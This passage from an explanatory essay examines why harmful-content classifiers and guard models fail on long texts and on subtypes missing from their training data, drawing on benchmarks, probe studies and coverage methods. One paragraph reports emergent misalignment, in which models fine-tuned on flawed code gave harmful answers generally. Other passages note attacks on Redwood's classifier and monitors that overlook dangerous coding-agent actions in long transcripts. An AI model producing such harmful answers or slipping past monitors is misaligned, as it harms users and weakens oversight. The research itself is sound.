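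When the models judged sentences in a list, they usually flagged about the right number, even if they picked the wrong ones, but they flagged too many when they judged sentences one at a time. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the individual sentences in the hate speech collection, although only 38% were hateful. It caught 89% of the hateful sentences, but fewer than half of those it flagged were hateful. Surrounding text reduced this over-flagging, which sometimes improved overall performance in the shorter lists. Some of the recall lost in longer texts may therefore have come from indiscriminate flagging.

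In lists of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. Mistral did slightly better in the middle third on two of the three collections. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, a sample at the very end was usually easier to detect than one in the middle. The tasks may explain the difference, since these models picked out numbered sentences while those in *LongGuard* gave one verdict on a whole text. Neither study supports a general rule that harmful content is easier or harder to detect at the end of a text than in the middle.

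Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm, both in the lists and in single sentences. In single sentences from the hate speech collection, Qwen caught 89% of the explicit cases and 69% of the implicit ones. A model may therefore miss a veiled threat even on its own, and the unrelated text in a long document makes the threat harder still to detect.

The lists make it possible to vary one factor at a time, but the posts in them are unrelated. In a real discussion, the surrounding posts might make a hostile remark stand out or seem harmless. Ghorbanpour and Fraser think the lack of connection between posts may even have made the task easier, because the models did not have to follow a narrative.

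### Training data or architecture?

Guard models learn mostly from short texts, so long documents are out-of-distribution for them. Their failure on long documents may therefore be another gap in coverage, because the training examples vary too little in length and in the amount of surrounding material. However, the mathematics of attention suggests that the architecture causes the failure and that more varied training data could only postpone it.

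The best evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which varied the training data and the architecture separately. Its probes are small classifiers that use the internal activity of a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of the text itself. They had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts combined a request with code from public repositories, up to a total of about a million tokens.

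| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens, short training prompts | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Windowed attention probe, short training prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

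The probes in the second and third rows have the same basic architecture, and adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 1%. That probe had failed because its training data did not cover long prompts. If the long training prompts were padded in the same way as the test prompts, the result may not hold for other kinds of long text. Long prompts also made training 22 times as expensive, largely because the internal activity for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory.

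Changing the architecture worked almost as well. The windowed probe calculates an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result as its score. Text outside the highest-scoring window cannot dilute the evidence inside it, so the probe worked on long prompts after training only on short ones. Designs like this reduce the variety the training data must cover.

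A probe is a small addition to a model that has already processed the whole text, so these results may not apply to an entire guard model. Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini models to classify the prompts directly, without training them for the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 6.1% of the long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones. The short and long tests used different requests, so small differences between them mean little, but the Flash and Pro results show that a large model can find a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens. Subtler harm may be harder to detect, since *Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger, reports that frontier models overlook dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts.

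*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a full guard model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On its developers' own test of long records from AI agents, the model caught 77% of the unsafe cases and flagged 2% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 23% and flagged 5%, and Qwen3Guard's strict setting caught 25% and flagged 2%. These results are consistent with long training texts helping, but AprielGuard's training data also included agent records, which the other models may hardly have encountered. Its advantage could come mostly from familiarity with that format rather than from training on long texts.

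Dilution of attention cannot fully explain why language models do worse on long texts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems, with filler between the facts and the question. One experiment blocked all attention to the filler, so that it could not take any away from the facts. The only remaining difference from a short text was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens in between, the accuracy of two small models still fell by 8 to 50 points, depending on the model and the task.

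These were not detection tasks, but the result may help explain why guard models also did worse when the harmful sample filled the whole text. Du and colleagues link the loss to earlier findings that models learn a positional bias during training. If so, even the effect of length alone would depend partly on coverage, though in the language model's original training data rather than in the labelled examples for the category.

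Asking a model to repeat the relevant facts and then answer from the repetition alone recovered much of the lost accuracy. On arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised one small model's accuracy from 36% to 67%. Similarly, GPT-3 at first missed the injury in the passage that dmz published, but found it when a commenter's prompt made it go through the text piece by piece. This is a single example, and the commenter had adjusted the prompt, but it suggests that GPT-3 could recognise the injury once it considered the words separately.

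A direct test would be to train a copy of an existing guard model further on its own short examples, padded to many lengths. Both harmful and harmless examples would need padding, or the model would learn to tell them apart by length. A second copy would get the same amount of extra training on unpadded examples. If only the first copy recovered its recall on long texts with unfamiliar filler, the original failure was due to gaps in training coverage. If neither recovered, or if the first copy failed again just beyond its longest training texts, the architecture would be the more likely cause. *LongGuard* leaves further training outside its scope.

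Until someone runs that test, poor coverage is the better explanation at the lengths studied so far, given the results with probes and with the larger Gemini models. But the proof about attention implies that a model trained on texts of one length may need new examples or a different design to handle much longer ones.

### Splitting the text into chunks

The most obvious remedy is to divide a long text into chunks, score each chunk, and flag the whole text if any chunk scores above the threshold. A harmful sentence is then scored with only the rest of its chunk. Chen, Wu and Hu found that splitting texts of 32,000 words into chunks of 256 words raised average F1 from 40% to 78%. On texts of 250 words, splitting made the results slightly worse.

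Every additional chunk is another opportunity for a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless text of k chunks with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a harmless text is split into 64 chunks, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one is flagged is 47%, assuming errors are independent. Keeping the rate for the whole text at 1% would require a rate of about 0.016% per chunk. Raising the threshold could achieve that, but it would lower recall.

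A classifier that wrongly flags one paragraph of a document will often flag similar paragraphs too, so its errors are not independent. In *LongGuard*, the models flagged 14% of harmless texts with a single chunk, between 35% and 44% with 64 chunks, depending on chunk size, and 75% with 512 chunks. The single-chunk rate was high partly because some of the harmless samples come from benchmarks designed to provoke false positives. However, the researchers had removed any filler that their screening models flagged, so unscreened documents could produce more false positives per chunk.

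Chen, Wu and Hu reduced the problem by choosing the chunk size according to the length of the text and leaving some texts whole. On their test data, average F1 rose from 65% to 82%, but the share of harmless texts flagged also rose, from 17% to 29%. F1 makes this trade-off look better than it would be on most platforms, because more than half of their texts were harmful. If only 100 of 100,000 documents were harmful, the same rates would produce about 29,000 false alarms instead of 17,000. The method also required the models to process almost three times as much text at the longest text length.

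Some classifiers accept only short texts, so longer ones have to be split. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model for detecting attempts to manipulate a chatbot, has a limit of 512 tokens. *AprielGuard* tested it by dividing long texts into overlapping chunks and taking the highest score. On benchmarks made up largely of single prompts, the classifier caught 77% of attacks and flagged 17% of harmless texts. On long agent records, it caught 75% of attacks and flagged 71% of harmless records, which is little better than flagging records at random. The records also differ in content from the single prompts, so chunking may not explain the entire change.

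Splitting text into chunks also separates sentences from the context needed to interpret them. In the earlier example of the crate that crushes Jackie's legs, the text conveys the injury only by saying that the timer runs out, so a chunk containing only that sentence describes nothing harmful. Conversely, a threat quoted in a court report may look like a real threat if the words introducing it fall into the previous chunk. Overlapping chunks help when the sentence and its context are close together, but not when they are pages apart.

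The windowed probe largely avoids this loss. Gemini processes the whole prompt before the probe divides it into windows, so its internal activity at each token can reflect everything that came earlier. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The windowed probe missed 26% of these attacks, while the ordinary attention probe that was also trained only on short prompts missed 36%. Taking the highest score can still cause false positives. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens instead of windows missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

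## Do models that already know the language need fewer examples?

A probe uses the internal activity of a model that has already learned a great deal about language, so it has less to learn from its labelled examples. Most current classifiers share this advantage because their developers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict hidden or upcoming words in a huge body of unlabelled text. This training leads the model to represent words that occur in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers. "Drowned" and "strangled" may therefore have similar lists before anyone labels any passages, so a classifier trained on stranglings may also recognise a drowning, even if none of its labelled examples contains one.

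### How a phrase can count without appearing in the sample

Mahabal, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Text Classification with Few Examples using Controlled Generalization*, show how this works with a classifier that had to identify which of 20 internet discussion groups a message came from. One training sample contained 320 messages, only 18 of them from the group about space. The phrase "space shuttle" occurred in none of the 320 but four times in the space group's test messages.

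The researchers gave the classifier features that a program had extracted from a large collection of unlabelled web pages. One feature marks words that tend to occur near "Saturn V", the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The table counts some of these words in the labelled messages.

| Word or phrase | Training, space group | Training, other groups | Test, space group | Test, other groups |
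|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocket | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| rockets | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| shuttle | 2 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| apollo | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| liftoff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| space shuttle | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| payload | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the training messages, words with the Saturn V feature occur nine times in the space group and twice elsewhere. Training can therefore give the feature a positive weight for the space group, and that weight applies to "space shuttle" the first time the phrase appears. Since "shuttle" alone did occur in training, a program that splits the phrase into two words could also have used what it learned from that word. "Payload" is a clearer example, because it never occurred in the training sample and all five of its test occurrences were in the space group.

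A pretrained model still needs labelled examples to show how far it should generalise. Wheat is a grass, like maize and sorghum, but it is also a plant, like peaches. Mahabal and colleagues point out that "barley" and "peaches" are both good evidence that a news story is about agriculture, but only "barley" is good evidence that it is about grain. Similarly, a stabbing is an injury, a crime and a use of a blade. A model may know all three groupings from pretraining, but only the injury grouping includes an accidental drowning.

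With few labels, a model can also fail to use what it learned in pretraining. On personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, a simple network with the web-page features reached an average F1 of 80.7 out of 100 after training on 320 comments, of which about 36 would have been attacks. BERT, which had much more extensive pretraining, scored 70.5. With 10,000 comments, BERT scored higher than the simple network, at 88.2 against 83.8. BERT did best on text-message spam even with 320 examples, so its poor performance with few examples depended on the task. Mahabal and colleagues also thought that different training settings might have helped it.

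### The case for a few hundred examples

Later models need fewer examples. A Google tutorial trains the Gemma model to detect hate speech using 200 examples from the ETHOS dataset and reports an F1 of 0.80. With 800 examples, F1 is 0.84. The probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one rises more, from 0.78 to 0.88, so the additional 600 examples did improve the classifier.

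The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), a Google Research blog post about detecting ads that break Google's rules. The method starts by giving a language model a description of the unwanted ads, such as clickbait, and having it label a large collection of ads. The model has not yet been trained for the task and misses many of the unwanted ads.

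A program then groups similar ads, grouping those labelled clickbait separately from those labelled harmless. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the model probably has trouble telling the two apart. From each overlap, the program sends human experts the pairs of ads that are most similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to judge, it prioritises those that cover more of the collection. Google uses some of the experts' labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process until the model's labels match the experts' as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or until the model stops improving.

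Krause and Chang tried this on two tasks, one simpler and one more complex, with two small versions of Google's Gemini model. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If a model and an expert agree on 90% of ads and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.5.

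| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, complex task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, complex task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with the expert labels. All four models stopped improving after five or six rounds, well below the level at which the experts agreed with each other.

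Besides size and selection, the small and large sets differed in label quality and in the share of ads that broke the rules. Crowd workers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the complex one), so models trained on the large sets learned from many wrong labels. About 40% of the expert-labelled ads broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. Krause and Chang report that the method needs labels with an agreement above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. Measuring how much the choice of borderline cases contributed would require the same experts to label a few hundred ads chosen at random. The test may also have favoured the new method, because the test ads came from the same selection process as the small training sets.

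Krause and Chang work for Google's advertising business, which developed and uses the method, so Google has an interest in the result. The experiments cut the number of training labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the post gives no quality scores.

Even so, the post is good evidence that a few hundred labels can be more useful than 100,000. The method also covers more than the number of labels suggests, because the program searches a huge collection before an expert labels anything. But it can miss a subtype that the first model confidently labels harmless. If there is no flagged ad nearby, there is no overlap, and no expert sees the subtype. Redwood's classifier gave a gruesome death a score of 0.10%, and a search for borderline cases could easily miss a mistake like that.

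Some systems work without labelled examples of the category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to judge. OpenAI recommends this approach in several situations, including when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better.

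The same report compares the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model with the general-purpose model it came from. On a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of several policies correctly, the general model scored 32.5% and the safeguard version 46.3%. Because both had the same pretraining, much of the ability to apply a policy came from the additional training.

### Removing a topic from the training set

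Unlike these results, the test mentioned earlier from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* shows what happens to a subtype that the labelled examples leave out. Islam and Surdeanu, who built the guardrail, removed four topics from WildGuardMix, one of the three datasets they used to train versions of it. The version in this test has only 86 million parameters.

| Topic | Score with the topic in training | Score without it |
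|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The results table labels these scores as F1, but the text calls the last one accuracy. If each test contained only unsafe prompts, false positives were impossible, so F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. An F1 of 62.2 would then mean the classifier caught only 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%. If the scores are accuracy, they equal recall, and the fall is from 87% to 62%.

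Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier had learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising words specific to each topic. The first three rows support this. The classifier only had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and requests for help with hurting someone have much in common with the requests about cyberattacks and hate speech that stayed in the training set. When the researchers removed disinformation, a closely related topic, harm caused by misinformation, also remained. A polite request for the full text of a novel resembles none of these. It violates a rule about ownership, which nothing else in the training set would have taught the classifier.

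The result is encouraging for violence, but narrow. The researchers removed prompts by topic label, so violent prompts filed under hate speech may have stayed in the training set. The test also concerned requests to a chatbot, so a classifier that recognises a request for help with a poisoning might still overlook a poisoning in a story.

### A model that knew but answered wrongly

Quintin Pope, a commenter on Redwood's follow-up, ran a small test of whether a more knowledgeable model would have solved Redwood's problem. He asked GPT-3 about a passage dmz had published in which a man dies gruesomely. GPT-3 missed the death when Pope asked about it directly, but found it when he added the words "Let's move through the text step by step" and the model went through the passage piece by piece.

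The wording of the instruction mattered. When Pope used the more common "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 often produced irrelevant reasoning. In one case it listed questions about how severe the injury was and who the victim was, then concluded that there was no injury.

Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because the passage came from an attack on Redwood's classifier. He thought the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same rewriting software. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, perhaps because the gentle opening distracted it, and that the interesting result was the effect of going step by step.

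Thomas is right that one correct answer is little evidence of how well a classifier based on GPT-3 would withstand an attack. But his objection doesn't explain the wrong answer, since nobody had written the passage to fool GPT-3. GPT-3 could identify that the man was hurt, but it did not use that information when it answered a plain question about the whole text. Of Alexander's two kinds of failure, then, this was not the one caused by a lack of knowledge of the world.

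Reasoning step by step makes it harder to set a cautious threshold, because the model answers yes or no instead of giving a score. Pope suggested running the model n times and flagging the text if at least k runs find violence, which makes the threshold roughly k/n. Matching Redwood's threshold of about 0.002 would require flagging a passage if even one run in 500 found violence. Another commenter, Sam Marks, proposed training a classifier on the passage together with the model's written reasoning, which would provide a score again.

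### What hundreds of thousands of other labels could not supply

A much larger experiment, on models far more capable than GPT-3, also found that general knowledge was not enough. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English datasets about hate speech and other harmful content, containing about 650,000 training examples. They turned each example into a question and answer, trained a four-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 on the results, and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. Most tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether a post is hateful or what kind of sexism it contains.

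For each of the nine datasets, they also trained a model on everything except that dataset. The table gives average scores out of 100. The first two rows, calculated from the published scores, separate the tasks by whether the remaining datasets included an equivalent question.

| Tasks | No training | Training on the other datasets | Training on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 with an equivalent elsewhere | 56.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
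| 6 with no equivalent, or only a partial one | 40.0 | 43.2 | 70.3 |
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Examples from other datasets provided about half of the total gain when they covered the same question, but hundreds of thousands of examples about related subjects provided only about a tenth. The rest of the gain had to come from the target dataset's own examples.

Much of what the model learned from those examples was probably the labelling team's definition. The untrained model received only a short question, without the labellers' definitions or guidelines, because these were unavailable for many of the datasets. In three of the datasets, the labels recorded whether an offensive post was aimed at a particular target. About half of the posts in one counted as targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two. On all three, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than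 with no training. General knowledge of English would not be enough for a model to work out which convention a team had adopted, although a written policy might be.

With full training, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 71.7, only 1.4 points more than the four-billion-parameter version. The 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer in the required form.

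Training on many similar examples can also damage abilities a model gained in pretraining. Edman and colleagues tested Qwen3, which learned many languages in pretraining, on harmful content in some of those languages. After training on the full English collection, it classified text in other languages worse than before. A copy trained on 1,000 examples from each dataset performed about as well as the original model on the classification tasks and generally improved on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each isolate one form of hate speech or one kind of harmless text that resembles it. When labels come from a narrow source, using fewer of them may therefore better preserve the coverage a model already has.

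### Does the model use the concept as the meaning of the label?

A model can already have a feature for injuries and still learn that the label "violent" means "mentions a weapon". In the earlier shortcut example, weapons and injuries appeared in exactly the same training passages. Their weights started equal, received the same adjustments and ended at 3 each. Suppose pretraining had instead set the injury weight to 1 and the weapon weight to −1. Training would still adjust both equally, so they would stay 2 apart and end at 4 and 2.

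| Passage | In the training data? | Equal start | Start favouring injury | Start favouring weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, someone hurt | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No weapon, nobody hurt | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weapon, nobody hurt | No | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| No weapon, someone hurt | No | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three classifiers give the same scores on the training data, but only the second gets a drowning right, and it does so because of where it started. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general result of this kind for logistic regression. Training from starting weights w₀ ends at

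ŵ = w* + Pw₀

where w* depends only on the labelled data, and P keeps the part of w₀ that concerns differences never found among the training examples. Pretraining therefore determines how the classifier treats such differences. Wherever the training examples do differ, their labels determine the weights and the starting point has no lasting effect.

This implies that pretraining should help with inputs unlike anything in the training data, but not when the training data contain every kind of case in misleading proportions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment, they tinted the training images so that colour predicted the label, then broke that link in the test images. Pretrained models lost about as much accuracy as models trained from scratch. When they tinted only the test images, pretrained models lost much less accuracy than models trained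 from scratch.

They also trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. After training on the whole collection, a pretrained model was hardly better on the group it classified least accurately than one would expect of a model trained from scratch. It did much better when trained instead on just 64 images, half of them real photographs and half copies in which the researchers had changed only the hair colour. All 64 showed women, yet the classifier also worked on men. Pretraining made up for the examples' lack of variety once they made clear that the label meant hair colour.

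These experiments used images, and the problem may be somewhat less severe for text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on language in which pretrained models learned more from the few exceptions to a shortcut. But labelled data can still mislead a pretrained language model. Islam and Surdeanu tested their guardrail on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The 86-million-parameter version wrongly flagged 5.6% of them after training on WildGuardMix and 40.0% after training on another dataset, AEGIS2.0. Both copies started from the same pretrained model, so the gap came from the labelled examples, but the datasets differ in several ways and the test does not show which of those differences caused it.

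A model can also learn something much broader than its trainers intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models, including GPT-4o, on a few thousand examples of computer code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational, so what the models learned depended on the apparent reason for the flaws.

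*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict the broad effect. OpenAI hypothesised that the features behind this effect form during pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for a link between the effect and what models already know. They recorded models' internal activity on each test question before the narrow training and used it to predict how harmful the answers would be after training. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions.

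## How can anyone tell what a dataset leaves out?

Developers can't easily predict how a pretrained classifier will treat a kind of violence missing from its training data, so they have to test for gaps. They usually test on a random held-out part of the labelled data, which is poorly suited to finding gaps because it shares those of the training set. Even if the held-out data include some drownings, a classifier that misses them all loses only one percentage point of recall if they make up 1% of the violent passages.

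*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading it can be to test a model only on new conversations from the datasets it was trained on. The researchers combined nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo, held back two, and split the other seven into training and test conversations. After training, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91.3 out of 100 on the test conversations from the seven datasets and 36.9 on the two held-back datasets. Its accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%.

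Unsafe conversations are rarer in the two unseen datasets, which by itself tends to lower F1. But the published scores also imply that the model caught only about a quarter to a third of them. A program that labeled every conversation safe would have been between 76% and 85% accurate.

### Counting combinations of attributes

One way to find gaps is to count the training examples that match each combination of attribute values. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) uses attributes that someone has chosen and recorded for every example. It calls a combination of values a pattern, which may leave some attributes unspecified. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than a chosen minimum of examples match it. The paper suggests a minimum of around 30, a common rule of thumb in statistics.

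Suppose someone records the weapon, the victim and the explicitness of 1,200 violent passages, with these invented results.

| | Adult, stated | Adult, implied | Child, stated | Child, implied | Animal, stated | Animal, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | 390 | 40 | 40 | 31 | 35 | 4 |
| Gun | 290 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 33 | 2 |
| No weapon | 110 | 45 | 31 | 6 | 40 | 3 |

Since a pattern can leave any attribute open, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 patterns. One of them is "gun, any victim, implied", which 67 passages match. If a pattern needs at least 30 passages to be covered, five patterns are uncovered. Implied harm to an animal has only nine passages, so that pattern and the three narrower ones that also specify the weapon attribute are uncovered. The fifth is implied harm to a child without a weapon, which has six passages.

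The three versions don't need to be listed separately, because a group of nine passages can't contain a subgroup of 30. Asudeh and colleagues therefore list only maximal uncovered patterns, which have too few examples but would have enough if any one of their attributes were left open. The two in this example are implied harm to animals and implied harm to children without a weapon. Counting each attribute separately would not reveal either gap, because every total is well above 30. The collection has 117 passages about animals, 173 about children, 235 without a weapon and 196 with implied harm.

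Asudeh and colleagues applied the method to records of 6,889 criminal defendants, published by the news organisation ProPublica, using sex, age group, race and marital status. They set the minimum at 10 records. Each value of the four attributes met it when taken alone, but they still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined only two values. For example, the records included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once.

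To find out whether gaps in coverage affect accuracy, the researchers trained a classifier to predict reoffending after removing all 100 Hispanic women from the training data. They tested it on 20 of these women, and it was right less than half the time. Adding the other 80 to the training set in steps improved its accuracy on the 20, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy was 76% at every step, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the change. With only 20 women in the test, the results for this group are very imprecise.

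The number of examples alone does not show how much harm a gap does. When the researchers left women of "other" races out of the training data, the model's accuracy on those women was 39%. When they left out men of "other" races instead, its accuracy on those men was 59%. The researchers suggest that the men were more similar to the people who remained in the training data.

The method's main limitation is that it covers only attributes someone has thought to record. In the grid above, all 235 passages without a weapon could be beatings, and the count would not reveal that drownings are missing. A count could have revealed Redwood's shortage of obvious injuries in odd settings only if someone had recorded both features for every snippet.

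Adding more attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten attributes with five values each give about 60 million patterns, and Asudeh and colleagues prove that even the list of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially. Many patterns also describe cases that rarely occur, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which to ignore.

### Distance to the nearest training example

Another approach needs no list of attributes. For each test text, a program finds the most similar training text and records how similar the two are. Test texts without a close match may be of a kind the training set lacks.

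*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* measures the similarity of two texts by removing common words such as "the", then dividing the number of words the texts share by the number of different words in the two together. Suppose the test sentence is "The guard stabbed the prisoner with a kitchen knife", which has five words left after the common ones are removed. The training sentence "The chef stabbed the waiter with a kitchen knife" shares three of them, out of seven different words, so the overlap is 0.43. A training sentence in which a warder cuts an inmate's throat shares no words with the test sentence. The harmless training sentence "The guard handed the prisoner a kitchen knife" shares four out of six, for an overlap of 0.67, which makes it the nearest of the three by this measure.

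Islam and Surdeanu calculated these overlaps for three datasets of chatbot prompts, comparing each test set with the training sets of the other two. The table lists their results alongside the F1 score of the largest version of their guardrail, which has 304 million parameters.

| Tested on | Trained on | Test prompts with overlap below 0.3 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 58% | 81.6 |
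| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 89% | 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 93% | 79.0 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 99% | 67.5 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 79% | 70.0 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 79% | 61.7 |

On AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, the guardrail did better after training on the dataset with more overlap. On ToxicChat, the overlaps were almost identical but the F1 scores differed by more than eight points. The training sets also differ in size and labelling, so three comparisons are weak evidence of how well overlap predicts performance.

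The overlaps are more useful for finding test prompts too close to the training data. About 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts had an overlap of at least 0.9 with some WildGuardMix training prompt. The score of 81.6 therefore partly reflects prompts worded almost the same as ones the guardrail was trained on.

Word overlap treats "stabbed" and "knifed" as unrelated. To avoid this, people can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents texts. A common measure of the similarity between embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

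a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a model represents a drowning as (3, 4), a stabbing as (4, 3) and a swimming lesson as (−4, 3). The drowning's similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 to the stabbing and 0 to the swimming lesson, so a training set of stabbings seems to cover it. A model that groups texts by setting might reverse the positions of the stabbing and the swimming lesson, and then the drowning would seem to be uncovered. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the result still depends on which model produced them.

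One could check a dataset's coverage using the classifier's internal representations, which determine its scores. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this with three toxicity classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They drew the tightest box they could around the representations of 9,900 toxic texts and checked how many of 100 other toxic texts from the same dataset fell inside it. The box contained 83% of them for a classifier built on GPT-2, but only 23% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

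Much of that difference may be unrelated to toxicity. A new text falls outside the box if it is higher or lower than all 9,900 others on any axis, and the chance of that is 2 in 9,901 for each axis. Llama 3.1 8B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, so if the axes were independent, only about 44% of new texts from the same source would fall inside. When the researchers replaced the box with a looser region made from bell curves, it contained up to 97% of the new texts. So whether a text counts as covered depends on the shape of the region as well as the representation.

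Kezins and colleagues also proved that every box contained points the classifier would score as harmless. They could not turn those points back into text, so nobody knows whether any of them corresponds to a real sentence.

### Tests of one ability at a time

Software engineers often check a program with inputs that each test one function and have a known correct output. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used this approach for hate speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. To decide what to test, they read earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. This gave them 59 candidate abilities, and they chose 29 that they could test with short English texts whose labels were clear.

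Eighteen of the tests cover different ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the researchers filled in with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five people labelled each case, and the researchers removed those on which too many labellers disagreed, along with any others from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases.

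The same method would work for violence. The template "The [VICTIM] drowned in the [PLACE]", with four victims and five places, gives 20 positive examples, and "The [VICTIM] bathed in the [PLACE]" gives 20 negative ones. If a classifier flagged 19 of the drownings and 18 of the baths, it would probably be responding to the mention of water, which the drowning examples alone would not reveal.

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial products and two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets described earlier. The table shows the share of cases that each BERT classifier and Google's Perspective tool labelled correctly in four of the tests.

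| Test | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 87% | 76% | 100% |
| Hate with spaces between the letters | 44% | 38% | 74% |
| Harmless negations, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% |

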